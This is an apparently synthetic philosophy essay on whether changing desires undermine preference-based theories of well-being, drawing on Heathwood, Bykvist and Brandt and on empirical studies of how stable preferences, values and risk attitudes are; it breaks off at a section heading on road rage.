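# Are a person's desires stable enough to guide action? The instability problem for preference-based theories of the good

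## Preference-based theories of the good and the argument from instability

Well-being is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Philosophers treat it as one kind of value among several, distinct from beauty and moral worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that a painting's beauty is not good for the painting, and that a morally admirable donation may or may not be good for the donor. On a preference-based theory, or desire theory, what a person desires or prefers determines what is good for that person. People are better off when they get what they want and worse off when they don't.

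A desire is for one thing, while a preference ranks one thing above another. A diner may desire both the fish and the lamb but prefer the lamb. Desire theorists usually count only intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. Heathwood (2016), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, gives the example of a woman who wants snow in the mountains only so that she can go on a skiing trip. She cancels the trip, the snow falls anyway, and she gains nothing from it. In the standard versions that Heathwood describes, a desire is fulfilled if the wanted state of affairs comes about, even if the person never hears of it, and fulfilling a stronger desire brings a larger benefit. Desire theorists disagree about whether it also matters how long the person has held the desire, and about how to judge a whole life. Some add up the fulfilments and frustrations in it. Others ask which whole life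 the person most wants to lead, which can give a different answer because a person may prefer a life with less fulfilment.

Desire theories have two main rivals. Hedonism is the view that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Objective-list theory is the view that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* credits this now-standard threefold division to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and argues for a more expansive classification.

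### Why let wants decide?

Many desire theorists start from the idea that a person's good should appeal to that person. If a man has no interest in opera, and would have none however much of it he heard, a lifetime's subscription hardly seems to benefit him. Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, quotes the best-known statement of this idea, Peter Railton's 1986 remark about "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Fanciullo adds that many philosophers accept the constraint but few agree on how to read it. On a loose reading, it does little to favour desire theories. Railton asked only that a person's good attract him in some degree if he were rational and aware, and since pleasure attracts nearly everyone, hedonists can usually meet that demand too. Desire theorists have a separate argument against hedonism, based on Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary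 device that gives its user any experience he likes. Someone who longs to write a great novel wants to actually write it, so a perfect illusion of having done so leaves the desire unfulfilled.

The theory also makes room for differences between people. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, asks that a public standard of welfare include the things each person wants for herself, weighted by the importance she attaches to them. Economists have a related motive, which Thoma (2020) calls anti-paternalist. They believe they should not impose their own idea of what is good for someone, and should override her view of what she wants only for the sake of other people. This is a better reason for consulting preferences than for thinking that preferences make things good. A liberal could believe that opera improves every life and still hold that nobody may force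 people to attend it.

Thomas Hobbes, an early source of the theory, also noticed that desires are unstable. In Part I of *Leviathan* (1651), he wrote that a man calls good whatever is the object of his appetite or desire, just after observing that the human body is in "continuall mutation", so that the same things cannot always cause the same appetites in a man. More than two centuries later, in *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick narrowed Hobbes's definition to what a person desires for itself and for himself. He immediately faced the objection that people often desire what they know to be bad for them on the whole, such as champagne that is sure to disagree with them. He then formulated, but did not finally adopt, a version on which a person's good is what he would desire if he could foresee perfectly, in feeling as well as in thought, what attaining it would be like. The theory took hold most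 firmly among economists. In 1920 A.C. Pigou still held that welfare consists of states of consciousness, and he used desires, which he measured by money, only as a way to measure it. His successors dropped the states of consciousness and took welfare to be the satisfaction of preferences. John Harsanyi wrote in 1977 that a person's own wants and preferences are the only ultimate criterion of what is good for that person. Among philosophers, John Rawls had by then revived Sidgwick's suggestion in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he identified a person's good with the plan of life that the person would settle on after careful reflection in the light of all the relevant facts.

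Economists and philosophers came to mean somewhat different things by a preference. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states, although most economists did not go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). The contrast between stated preferences, which are what people say they prefer, and revealed preferences, which are what their choices suggest they prefer, comes from this tradition. A man who says he would rather save but spends his whole salary every month has a stated preference for saving and a revealed preference for spending. Philosophers worried more about ignorance, and distinguished the desires a person actually has from those he would have under better conditions. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, reported an apparent consensus among desire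 theorists that actual desires are not the ones that count.

### The argument

The instability argument sets Hobbes's remark about the changing body against his definition of the good. Desires, its proponents hold, change too readily to serve as a standard for choice. Richard Brandt, himself an early advocate of the desire theory, came to call changing desires its fundamental difficulty. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes the task as one of finding a stable standard of well-being when unstable preferences set the standard. In premises, the argument runs:

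1. A person's preferences fix what is good for that person.
2. A person's preferences vary.
3. A standard can guide a choice only if its verdict on that choice does not shift with when the person consults it or with which option the person takes.
4. So a person's preferences provide no standard that can guide choice.

The third premise allows different things to be good for a person at different times. If a man wants porridge on cold mornings and toast on warm ones, a desire theorist can consistently recommend porridge in January and toast in July, because these are two different choices. The problem arises when preferences from different times, or from different possible futures, bear on the same choice. Suppose a woman must decide by Friday whether to sell her flat. If on Tuesday she prefers to sell it and on Thursday she prefers to keep it, and she has learnt nothing in between, then the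 answer she gets from her preferences depends on little more than the day she consults them.

Not every change of preference supports the second premise, either. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, someone buys fluoride toothpaste because she thinks it prevents cavities. If she loses that belief, she may switch brands even though her intrinsic desire for healthy teeth has not changed. Some writers have argued that all apparent changes in preference are like this, and that the underlying preferences are fixed. The entry's objections to this view include the ordinary experience of outgrowing childhood pleasures and the practice of self-restraint, which makes little sense unless people can change what motivates them. The argument from instability requires intrinsic desires to change, and how much they do is an empirical question.

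The conclusion also does not follow from the premises as stated. Preferences could vary while the verdict based on them stayed the same, just as a student's marks vary from week to week but the rule for averaging them gives one result for the year. The argument therefore rests on the unstated premise that if preferences vary, so does the verdict.

### Three ways in which preferences vary

Preferences vary over time, sometimes only because a date is getting closer. The encyclopedia entry describes a person who prefers one apple today to two apples tomorrow, but who also prefers, today, two apples in 51 days to one apple in 50. This combination is impossible in the model of discounting that economists have long used, which divides the value of a good by (1 + *r*) for each day of delay. In that model, one apple today beats two tomorrow only if 1 is greater than 2/(1 + *r*), and pushing both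 options back by fifty days divides both sides by the same amount, which leaves their order unchanged. Psychologists have proposed a hyperbolic model instead, in which value falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. If a good *t* days away keeps a fraction 1/(1 + 2*t*) of its value, one apple today is worth 1 and two tomorrow are worth about 0.67, while at fifty days' distance the single apple is worth about 0.0099 and the pair about 0.0194. The person plans to wait for two apples but takes one when the fiftieth day comes, so his ranking of the same two options has reversed even though his liking for apples has not changed.

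Preferences also vary with the option chosen. A man who has never kept a dog wonders whether to get one. If he does, he will grow attached to it and prefer his life with the dog, but if he does not, he will go on preferring his free weekends. Waiting might help the woman with the flat, but it will not help him, because only one of the two preferences will ever exist. Adaptive preferences are a related case. They are preferences that have shifted to fit the options a person has, as when a tenant who cannot afford a garden stops wanting one. Here limited options cause the shift, and the person may never have made a choice.

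Finally, preferences vary with how a question is worded. A new employee reads a form that offers dental cover for £20 a month, and she declines. Had the form included the cover and offered her £20 a month more in pay to give it up, she would have kept it. The options are the same in both versions, and she could have given both answers on the same afternoon, knowing the same facts. This kind of variation is in one respect the most awkward for a desire theorist, because the apple-eater and the dog-owner at least have definite preferences at each point, whereas the employee may have had no preference about dental cover until the form prompted one.

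### What the variation is supposed to prove

A critic who points to this instability may be making any of three charges. The strongest is that there is no fact about what is good for the person. The man would prefer life with the dog if he got it, and life without it if he never did. Any ranking of the two lives has to rely on one of these preferences, and he has no preference that settles which one to use. A more cautious critic accepts that there is a fact but denies that the person can know it in advance. What is good for the man may depend on how much he will want a dog's company in ten years. There may be a definite answer to that, but he has no good way of finding it out today.

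The remaining objection is that even if there is a fact about which option is better, and the person knows it, he cannot act on it. Bykvist describes a person who will prefer being single if he marries and prefer being married if he stays single. If the preferences he ends up with decide which life is better, he can work out that whichever option he takes, the other will be better. He therefore has no advice he could follow, even though he isn't missing any relevant knowledge.

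The charges need separate answers, and an answer to one can make another harder to meet. A desire theorist who appeals to the preferences a person would have after ideal reflection may establish that there is a fact about that person's good, but it would be a fact that hardly anybody could discover. According to the encyclopedia entry on preferences, there seems to be no easy way to determine what someone's ideally considered preferences would be.

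### The replies, and where each one breaks the argument

Some desire theorists keep actual desires but select or weigh them by a rule. Concurrentism is the view that fulfilling a desire benefits a person only if they still have the desire when it is fulfilled. *Well-being and the problem of unstable desires* defends a stability-adjusted theory, in which a desire's weight depends on its average strength and on how long the person holds it. Defenders of either view can accept all three premises because they reject the unstated step. For a concurrentist, whether a house by the sea is good for a woman at seventy depends on what she wants at seventy. The answer is the same whether she asks at thirty or at eighty, though at thirty she may not know it.

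Others defer to second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, such as a smoker's wish not to want a cigarette. They deny the second premise for these desires, on the grounds that a person's view of which cravings to heed is steadier than the cravings themselves. That claim needs evidence, because people also change their minds about what sort of person to be.

A corrective theory, also known as an informed-desire or idealised theory, counts only the desires a person would have if free of error and ignorance. In a common variant, a person's good is what an ideal adviser, a fully informed and rational version of that person, would want for the actual person. Corrective theorists also deny the second premise for the desires that count, because they hope a person's preferences would become stable once the mistakes were gone. Bykvist doubts that they always would, since a fully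 informed person's desires still depend on his character, and a large enough choice can change his character.

The last reply is to deny the first premise and abandon the preference-based theory for hedonism or a list of objective goods. For a hedonist, the balance of pleasure over pain in a life does not depend on when anyone assesses it or on what the person would have preferred. This answers the charge that there is no fact of the matter, but forecasting the pleasures of a life with a dog is not obviously easier than forecasting the preferences. An objective-list theorist can also explain why desires shift. People want things because they think them good, as Aristotle held, so their desires change when their opinions do, even though the value of friendship stays the same. But anyone who takes this view has to explain how friendship benefits a person who does not want it, would not enjoy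 it, and would still not want it after learning everything about it.

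## How much people's desires change: the measurements

The second premise of the instability argument is that a person's preferences vary. Psychologists and economists have gathered evidence on how much preferences vary over intervals from a few minutes to several decades. This evidence is easy to misread, because a person can give two different answers without having changed.

### Change, noise and rank order

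Suppose a woman rates her willingness to take risks at 6 out of 10 in March and at 4 in September. She may have become more cautious, or she may have read the question differently the second time or wavered between two numbers on both occasions. Researchers call variation that doesn't reflect a real change measurement error, or noise, and treat each score as the sum of a true value and a random error. A measure's reliability is the share of the variation in scores between people that comes from differences in their true values. If the reliability is 0.6, 40 per cent of that variation is noise.

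To find out how stable an attitude is, researchers usually question the same people twice and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. This test–retest correlation is 1 if people's relative positions stay exactly the same, and 0 if the first score is no guide to the second. If the errors on the two occasions are independent and the measure is equally reliable both times, then:

test–retest correlation = reliability × stability of the true values

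A correlation of 0.5 could therefore come entirely from real change in the attitude or entirely from noise in the measurement. Repeating the question after different intervals helps to separate the two, because noise lowers the correlation as much after a month as after ten years, whereas real changes build up. If the correlation is 0.5 after a month and still 0.5 after ten years, noise is the more likely explanation.

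Averages can also hide changes in individuals. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, compare a population to the lifts in a skyscraper, whose average height hardly varies although each lift keeps moving. Conversely, if everyone in a village cares less about excitement each year by the same small amount, the village average falls, but the villagers keep the same ranking and the correlation between their earlier and later scores stays at 1.

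The instability argument is about how a person ranks her own options, which neither statistic quite measures. Suppose Ana scores 6 for adventure and 5 for security, while Ben scores 4 and 3. Over ten years, each loses a point on adventure and gains a point on security. Ana still scores higher than Ben on both values, so their rank order is perfectly stable, but both have gone from ranking adventure above security to ranking it below.

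### Urges

Passing urges are the desires that come and go fastest. In *Everyday Temptations*, Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012) gave 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, a handheld device that signalled seven times a day for a week. Most were students, and their average age was 25. At each signal, they reported any desire they were having or had had in the past half hour, its strength and duration, whether it conflicted with another goal, and whether they had resisted it or acted on it. They described 7,827 desires, most often for food, sleep or drink. The median desire had lasted 16 to 20 minutes. Nearly half conflicted at least mildly with another goal, and participants acted on 48 per cent of all the desires they reported.

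People's preferences can outlast these short durations, because Hofmann and colleagues defined a desire as an episode in which something pleasant or relieving holds a person's attention. A man who stops thinking about lunch because he has eaten it will probably want lunch again tomorrow. The participants also reported how long they had felt a desire so far, so the desires they were still feeling may have lasted longer. Many of the desires that matter most to a desire theorist, such as a parent's wish that her children do well, persist through hours when the person isn't thinking about what she desires.

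The study is more troubling for anyone who wants to infer preferences from behaviour. Participants acted on about 70 per cent of the desires they did not try to resist and about 17 per cent of those they did. After heavy drinking, resistance lowered the rate only from 66 to 55 per cent. Participants were also more likely to act on a desire when people around them were already doing the desired activity. The strength of a desire did not predict whether it conflicted with the person's other goals, so felt strength alone cannot distinguish a temptation from a harmless wish. Desires that participants had felt for longer tended to be stronger, so strength and duration would often favour the same desires in a stability-adjusted theory, which counts both, at least over minutes and hours.

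### Tastes, and how well people forecast them

Tastes last longer than urges, but people remember them changing. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports a survey of 7,130 adults aged 18 to 68, who named their favourite type of music, holiday, food and hobby, and their best friend. Some then said whether each answer would have been the same ten years earlier, and others whether it would be the same ten years later. The study compared the forecasts of people at one age with the memories of people ten years older, so that both groups were describing the same decade of life. At every stage of adulthood, the older group remembered more change than the younger group expected. The same pattern appeared among 2,717 adults who rated the importance of ten basic values, and among 7,519 who completed a personality questionnaire. The paper calls this the end of history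 illusion because people seem to believe that they have recently become the person they will remain.

A smaller experiment measured the mistake in dollars. Among 170 adults, those who named their current favourite band said they would pay an average of $129 to see it in ten years' time, while those who named their favourite band of ten years ago said they would pay an average of $80 to see it that week.

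Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that *The End of History Illusion* had followed nobody over time and relied on people's memories of themselves. He also thought the concert comparison unfair, since someone who loved a band ten years ago may have heard its later albums or already seen it several times. The original paper had tried to address the worry about memory with an American survey that measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, roughly a decade apart. The correlation between the two measurements was 0.52, almost the same as the 0.51 between current and remembered personality in the paper's own sample. The correlation between current and predicted personality was 0.65. But the American survey used a different questionnaire, and the original paper had no such check for values or tastes.

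The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a subtler problem, which Berreby explained on the website Big Think. People may expect to change without knowing how. Suppose that each of a woman's five favourites has a 40 per cent chance of changing within ten years. Her best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, so she predicts no changes, even though she can expect two. The same problem arises with numerical scales. If *c* is her present score and *X* is her uncertain future score, she would sensibly predict a change of |E(*X*) − *c*|, where E is the average over the possible futures. The change she should expect to look back on is E|*X* − *c*|, which is never smaller and is usually larger. The gap that Quoidbach and colleagues found could therefore appear even if nobody was under an illusion.

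The paper's supplement suggests how much Ellenberg's objection matters. Participants had answered the questions about favourites on a four-point scale from certainly the same to certainly different, and the paper reduced their answers to "same" and "different". On the full scale, which allowed unsure participants to hedge, the gap between forecast and memory was still statistically significant, but the standardised effect was 0.06 instead of 0.19. This is roughly what one would expect if the objection explained much of the gap but not all of it. A separate group of 1,163 adults, who said how much they had changed or would change as a person, also expected less change than they remembered.

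Researchers who followed people over time have disagreed about how to measure whether people underestimate how much they will change. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used the same American survey to challenge the claim that they do, and Quoidbach and colleagues replied with a reanalysis that supported it. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, accepted that people's satisfaction had moved by an average of 0.97 points on an eleven-point scale over nine years, against a predicted 0.82. But they pointed out that only 36 per cent of people had expected too little change, while 38 per cent were accurate and 26 per cent had expected too much. Noise may explain part of the average gap, because people gave their present and predicted ratings in one sitting, whereas the change they experienced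 is the difference between two questionnaires nine years apart, each with its own errors.

Satisfaction is not a preference, and it is risky to generalise from one kind of change to another. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* reports that laypeople underestimated changes in personality far more often than changes in leisure and social life. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* is more relevant because it covered values as well as personality and performance. On average, its participants underestimated how much they changed, both in advance and in retrospect, which counts against Jarrett's suspicion that memory exaggerates change. The tendency may not be universal, though. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* describes experiments in which British participants expected less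 change in their values than they remembered, but Chinese participants expected about as much as they remembered.

Forecasting errors bear on the critics' more cautious charge, that a person cannot know in advance what is good for her. On a concurrentist view, the woman who wonders at thirty about a house by the sea has to predict her desires at seventy, and she will probably overestimate how closely they will resemble her present ones.

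### Preferences that appear with the question

Surveys of this kind are based on the assumption that people have a preference before anyone asks about it. Psychologists call a preference "constructed" when a person seems to form it while answering. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that the same person may rank two bets differently depending on how she has to respond. They paired a bet with a good chance of a modest win with one that had a small chance of a large win. Many participants chose the bet with the better chance of winning, but when they priced each bet separately, they put a higher price on the one with the larger prize.

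Suppose a woman is offered a choice between a 90 per cent chance of £10 and a 10 per cent chance of £90, each worth £9 on average. She chooses the first bet. But when asked for the lowest price at which she would sell each bet, she says £8 for the first and £12 for the second, so her prices rank the second higher. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people who set a price start from the size of the prize and adjust too little for the odds, while people who choose give the odds more weight. As with the employee and her dental cover, the conflict is not between an earlier and a later self. The reversal is also a problem for economists, who, as *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* notes, usually assume that preferences don't depend on how they are measured.

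In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues went further and gave people the option they had rejected. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the procedure. Participants looked at fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces, picked the more attractive face in each pair, and then explained their choice with the photograph in hand. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected. Participants missed 87 per cent of the swaps at the time, and 70 per cent of the swaps were still undetected after the experiment. Some participants justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, researchers found no significant difference in certainty, detail or emotion between explanations of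 swapped and genuine choices.

Other experimenters have since produced this effect, known as choice blindness, with consumer products and moral opinions. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* argues that forgetting alone does not produce it. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that the false feedback can make people like the swapped-in option more within seconds. However, *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from participants' pupils and behaviour that some of them detect a swap without reporting it.

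This does not show that all preferences are invented. A mild liking for one stranger's face over another's is about as weak as a preference can be, and nobody has shown the same effect for an attachment as strong as a parent's to a child. The experiments cast more doubt on people's explanations than on their preferences, because fluent reasons for a choice are poor evidence that the person made it. If a person had no preference before being asked, a desire theorist can say that neither option was better for them. That seems right for two photographs, but it is harder to accept for a decision about how much of a salary to put into a pension. A person may have no ranking of the options until they fill in the form, even though a great deal depends on what they choose.

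### Attitudes to risk

Many economists have assumed that people's tastes are stable. *Does the COVID-19 pandemic lockdown affect risk attitudes?* summarises George Stigler and Gary Becker's argument that changes in prices, incomes and similar circumstances could explain differences in consumption without any change in underlying preferences. Attitudes to risk are a good test of this assumption because very large numbers of people have answered the same questions about risk in long-running surveys.

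The largest synthesis is *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 358 measures of risk preference from 33 long-running panels with 579,114 respondents. Some measures ask people how willing they are to take risks. Others ask how often they do risky things, such as drinking or smoking, and a smaller number record choices in tasks such as lotteries. The paper's model estimates noise separately from real change. Average reliability was 0.61 for self-described willingness, 0.60 for the frequency of risky behaviour, and 0.25 for the tasks. Within the frequency measures, reliability ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks.

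Three quarters of the variation between people in a typical task was therefore noise. Someone who takes the risky lottery this month and the safe one next month has probably not become more cautious. Once the noise was set aside, the three types of measure showed a similar pattern of some change over the years but also a good deal of long-term stability.

If noise is the problem, combining many measures should help, because random errors partly cancel out. In 2017, Renato Frey and colleagues extracted a single general factor from 39 measures of risk taking. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* gives the factor's six-month retest correlation as 0.85, much higher than the figures for many of the individual tasks. Just over a hundred people took the tests twice, so this estimate is less certain than those from the large panels, but it fits what the formula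 for noise predicts.

Even stable measures of risk preference agreed poorly with each other. Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.17 between different measures, and of about 0.1 or less between measures of different types. Poor reliability explained almost none of this disagreement. A man may describe himself as bold year after year and still choose the safe option in every lottery task. His stated and revealed preferences would then both be stable, but a desire theorist would still have to decide which of them determines what is good for him.

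Some of the "noise" in these measurements may also be real change in preference. If a man feels daring on Tuesday and timid on Thursday because his mood has changed, he may have had two different preferences. Researchers who survey him once a year will count the difference as error. That is reasonable for psychologists who want to describe his character, but a desire theorist who counts actual desires cannot dismiss Tuesday's preference just because it was short-lived.

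### Values over decades

The most general things these surveys measure are broad values, including security, benevolence, achievement and hedonism. People rate how important each is to them. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* followed adults from 2008 to 2020. Averaged across the values, the correlation between people's earlier and later ratings was 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve.

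The small drop over the next eleven years suggests that much of the first figure's shortfall from 1 is noise in the ratings. If people's values hardly changed in the first year, the reliability of the ratings was about 0.53. Dividing 0.44 by 0.53 gives about 0.83 as the twelve-year stability of the values themselves. This is a rough upper estimate, since any real change during the first year would lower it.

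Values also seem to become more stable with age. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* uses a German panel whose members were 21 on average in 1990 and in their mid to late forties by 2016. For conservation, which covers values such as security and tradition, the correlation between successive surveys rose from 0.46 at the start to 0.72 at the end. For self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power, it rose from 0.43 to 0.64. For openness to change, it fell before rising to 0.65. Quoidbach and colleagues likewise found that older people remembered and expected less change in their values and tastes than younger people did. A person's values at twenty-one are therefore a weaker guide to her later values than those she holds at forty-five, yet people make many of their most lasting choices when they are young.

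### What is left of the premise

Urges do vary, but this is mostly a minor problem for preference-based theories, since an urge often lapses because the person has satisfied it. Tastes probably change a fair amount over a decade, although the evidence depends heavily on memory. General attitudes to risk are moderately stable, and much of the apparent inconsistency in single choices is noise. Broad values are more stable still, especially from middle age. The desires that shape a life are therefore fairly stable, contrary to the critic's claim of constant flux, but a desire theorist cannot treat them as fixed, because even the values people hold most steadily can undergo real change over twelve years.

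The theorist cannot rely on broad values alone to guide choice, because a value such as security does not determine which option to choose. The woman deciding whether to sell her flat may have cared about security all her life and still not know whether a home or money in the bank would give her more of it. Better information could settle that question, but not how much security she should give up for a more exciting life. That depends on the relative weight of the two values, each of which may look perfectly stable in a survey.

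Suppose that keeping the flat would give her 6 units of security and 3 of excitement, and that selling it would give her 3 of security and 6 of excitement. If she weights security at 5.1 and excitement at 5.0, keeping the flat scores 45.6 and selling scores 45.3. If the weights swap, selling scores higher. No survey could detect a shift that small, and it would barely affect her standing relative to other people.

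The theorist can fairly answer that when a choice is this close, the woman loses very little by getting it wrong. Her values would settle the matter if one option were much better on both counts. This answer works as long as the weights are roughly the same whichever option she takes, but it does not help the man thinking of getting a dog, because his choice will change the weights, possibly by a lot.

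## A lapsed birthday wish and a burst of road rage: which moment of a desire counts

Brandt complained that the same person can take different attitudes to the same event at different times. Someone may want something now that she did not want last year, and may later wish it had never happened. Heathwood gives the example of a man who wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday. As the day approaches, his interests change and he becomes strongly averse to jumping. He cannot satisfy both his old wish to jump and his new aversion to it.

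Few people would make him jump. Heathwood finds it plausible that the man should stay on the ground for his own good, perhaps no matter how long or how strongly he wanted to jump before, as long as he won't spend later years wishing he had. A desire theorist who agrees still needs a rule that explains why, and a rule that gives the right result for the skydiver can give the wrong one for other people.

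### Present desires, all desires, or desires that last

The simplest rule is to count only the desires a person has at the time of the choice. This rule keeps the skydiver on the ground, but Heathwood (2005) shows in *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that it can go badly wrong. Suppose a man wants to play pushpin, a simple children's game, but after one more day he will want poetry instead for the rest of his life. If a friend has to give him one or the other permanently, the rule favours pushpin, and he gets decades of a game he no longer wants. The rule also doesn't answer the instability argument, because what it recommends depends on the day the friend asks.

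A theorist could count all the desires a person has over a lifetime, including past ones. Heathwood sets out a version of this theory, which he does not endorse, in which each fulfilled desire adds value equal to its duration multiplied by its average strength. Each frustrated desire subtracts value in the same way, and the total is how well the life goes. He tests it on Ellie, a teenage rock fan who wants live rock music at her fiftieth birthday party. A month before the party, she realises that she now finds rock loud and childish and prefers easy listening. Suppose she wanted rock at strength 5 for 400 months and has wanted easy listening at strength 10 for one. The desire for rock then counts for 2,000 and the desire for easy listening for 10, so her friends should apparently play rock, even though it would make her miserable. The theory does at least give the same verdict whenever it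 is applied. But people adopt a desire theory partly to stop others from deciding what is good for a person, and this version lets a desire Ellie formed as a teenager and no longer has override what she wants now.

Some desire theorists look instead to a person's preferences between whole lives, but these can change as well. Heathwood describes a father who has a week to decide whether to give up his life for his children's sake. He prefers the sacrifice on Monday, when he feels generous, and the longer life on Tuesday, when he feels spiteful. On Wednesday he returns to his first preference, and on Thursday he loses it again out of fear. He knows the same facts throughout. If the better life is the one he prefers, then which life is better changes daily, and he can't settle the question by consulting his preferences again. Similarly, if Socrates kept changing his mind while he was alive about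 whether he would rather have been a carpenter, there may now be no fact about which life would have been better for him.

Concurrentism, as Heathwood's dissertation states it, avoids these results because it counts a desire as satisfied only if a person gets something while wanting it. Ellie does not want rock on the night of the party, so playing it would satisfy no desire of hers. The pushpin player loses one day of what he wants and gains years of it. The moral philosopher R.M. Hare had earlier proposed a similar restriction, which counts what a person wants today for today and what she wants tomorrow for tomorrow, but not what she wants today for tomorrow. As with the house by the sea, the answer no longer depends on when anyone asks the person.

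Heathwood concedes that the idea of getting something "at the same time" is not perfectly clear. Hare's rule excludes every desire about another time. A mother may want her children to flourish after her death, when she can no longer have that desire. Under Hare's rule, whether they flourish makes no difference to her well-being. Many people's plans are mostly about the future, so the rule leaves out much of what they care about.

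### Whether lapsed desires count for anything

The case for counting lapsed desires needs only two premises. The first is that fulfilling a desire benefits the person whose desire it is. The second is that a desire is fulfilled when its object comes about, whether or not the person still has the desire. If both are true, the skydiver benefits from the jump even though he now dreads it. Concurrentists reject the second premise. They hold that pushing the man out of the plane cannot fulfil his wish to jump, because he no longer has that wish.

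Derek Parfit suggested a way to accept the argument for only some desires. In a passage that Heathwood quotes, someone wants to swim when the moon rises, but only if he still wants to then. Parfit calls this desire conditional on its own persistence, and holds that no one needs to take account of it once it has gone. The skydiver's wish was presumably conditional in the same way. A woman's wish to have her ashes scattered at sea is different, because it doesn't depend on her still wanting this when she is dead. Parfit's distinction would explain why people feel bound by her wish and not by the skydiver's, although Heathwood doubts that people follow the wishes of the dead for the dead person's benefit.

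The distinction does not resolve Ellie's case. At sixteen she may have insisted on rock at her party even if she came to prefer easy listening. Her desire was then unconditional, and on Parfit's test it still counts when she is fifty. Heathwood thinks that her friends should obviously still play easy listening, and that Ellie could fairly call her younger self foolish and dogmatic. This seems right, because an unconditional wish shows how stubborn she was at sixteen, which is a poor reason to think she will gain more from rock at fifty. Some desire theorists disagree. H.E. Baber holds that fulfilling unconditional past desires contributes to a person's well-being, according to *Past Desires and Well-being*, a University of Oxford talk that sets out to refute the view.

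Dale Dorsey accepts that lapsed desires count. As Heathwood describes his view, fulfilling a past desire benefits a person retroactively, at the time when he had the desire. If the skydiver jumps at forty, the jump makes his thirties go better, but not his birthday. Dorsey therefore never has to say that something is good for a man at a time when he does not want it. This timing can seem strange in ordinary cases, though. A woman who trains all winter for a marathon would receive most of the benefit of finishing it while she was still training.

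It is also unclear whether Dorsey's view implies that the man shouldn't jump, because jumping would still do his younger self some good. Heathwood suggests that in the skydiving case people may care only about present and future benefits. People may well feel this way, but the attitude needs a justification. We don't ordinarily have to decide whether to benefit our past selves, because we can't. If Dorsey is right, the man can benefit his younger self by jumping, so he needs a reason not to jump.

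Like Dorsey, Donald Bruckner and Mark Vorobej deny that a desire has to exist at the same time as its object. Atus Mariqueo-Russell lists all three in *Well-being and the problem of unstable desires*, and cites Bykvist for the opposing point that a concurrentist can avoid saying that people benefit when desires they have lost are fulfilled. Bykvist's side has the more believable answer, at least for the skydiver and Ellie.

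The opposite case, regret, is also a problem for Hare's rule. If the man doesn't jump and then strongly wishes for years that he had, Heathwood allows that it might have been in his interest to force himself out of the plane. If so, desires about the past can count when desires about the future do not. Heathwood's explanation is that a person who wants something to happen next year cannot yet experience the satisfaction of that desire, while a person who is glad that something happened last year often knows that he has got what he wanted.

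This would favour adding awareness to the theory. On the view in Heathwood's dissertation, a person benefits when he wants something and, at the same moment, believes that he has it. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* is stricter, and requires him to be aware both that he has the desire and that its object is real, so a false belief would not be enough. Either version would explain why the skydiver's lapsed wish does nothing for him. But either would also imply that a husband who is strongly averse to his wife's having an affair loses no well-being if she has one and he never finds out. Many people want a desire theory precisely because it allows for such losses.

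### Brandt's turn to happiness

Brandt concluded that no desire theory could deal with unstable desires, and he turned to a happiness theory instead. Heathwood treats Brandt's 1979 book as a defence of the desire theory and dates the change of mind to a 1982 paper. Happiness has an advantage here because a desire at thirty can be about an event at forty, while an enjoyment at thirty is over by then. A happiness theorist therefore has no old wish to weigh against the skydiver's fear. She asks how much he would enjoy or suffer in the air and afterwards, and compares the total with that for a birthday on the ground. She can treat the regretful man the same way, because his years of regret are unpleasant and count towards the total.

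How far this takes Brandt from desires depends on what enjoyment is. Heathwood argues that pleasure consists in wanting something to be so while believing that it is so. He concludes that the best version of hedonism and the best version of the desire theory are the same theory. If he is right, adding up a person's enjoyments means adding up desires, but only those the person has at the time and believes are fulfilled. Brandt would then have escaped the problem of changing desires by adopting a form of concurrentism, which he could have done without giving up the desire theory.

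If Heathwood is wrong, and pleasure is a distinctive feeling that a person could have without wanting it, then appealing to happiness avoids the instability problem, because what is good for a person no longer depends on anyone's preferences. But the theorist loses the advantages that drew people to desire theories. A writer in the experience machine who only seems to have written a great novel would be as well off as one who really wrote it, if both enjoyed it equally. And a man of thirty-nine deciding whether to book a parachute jump would still have to predict how he will feel in the plane.

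Happiness theorists also have to compare strong feelings that pass quickly with milder ones that last. A driver may get intense satisfaction from shouting at someone who cut him off, and very little from typing the final sentence of a book that took him three years. A hedonist would then count the shout as the better moment. Concurrentists face the same problem when they compare desires.

### What a burst of road rage is worth

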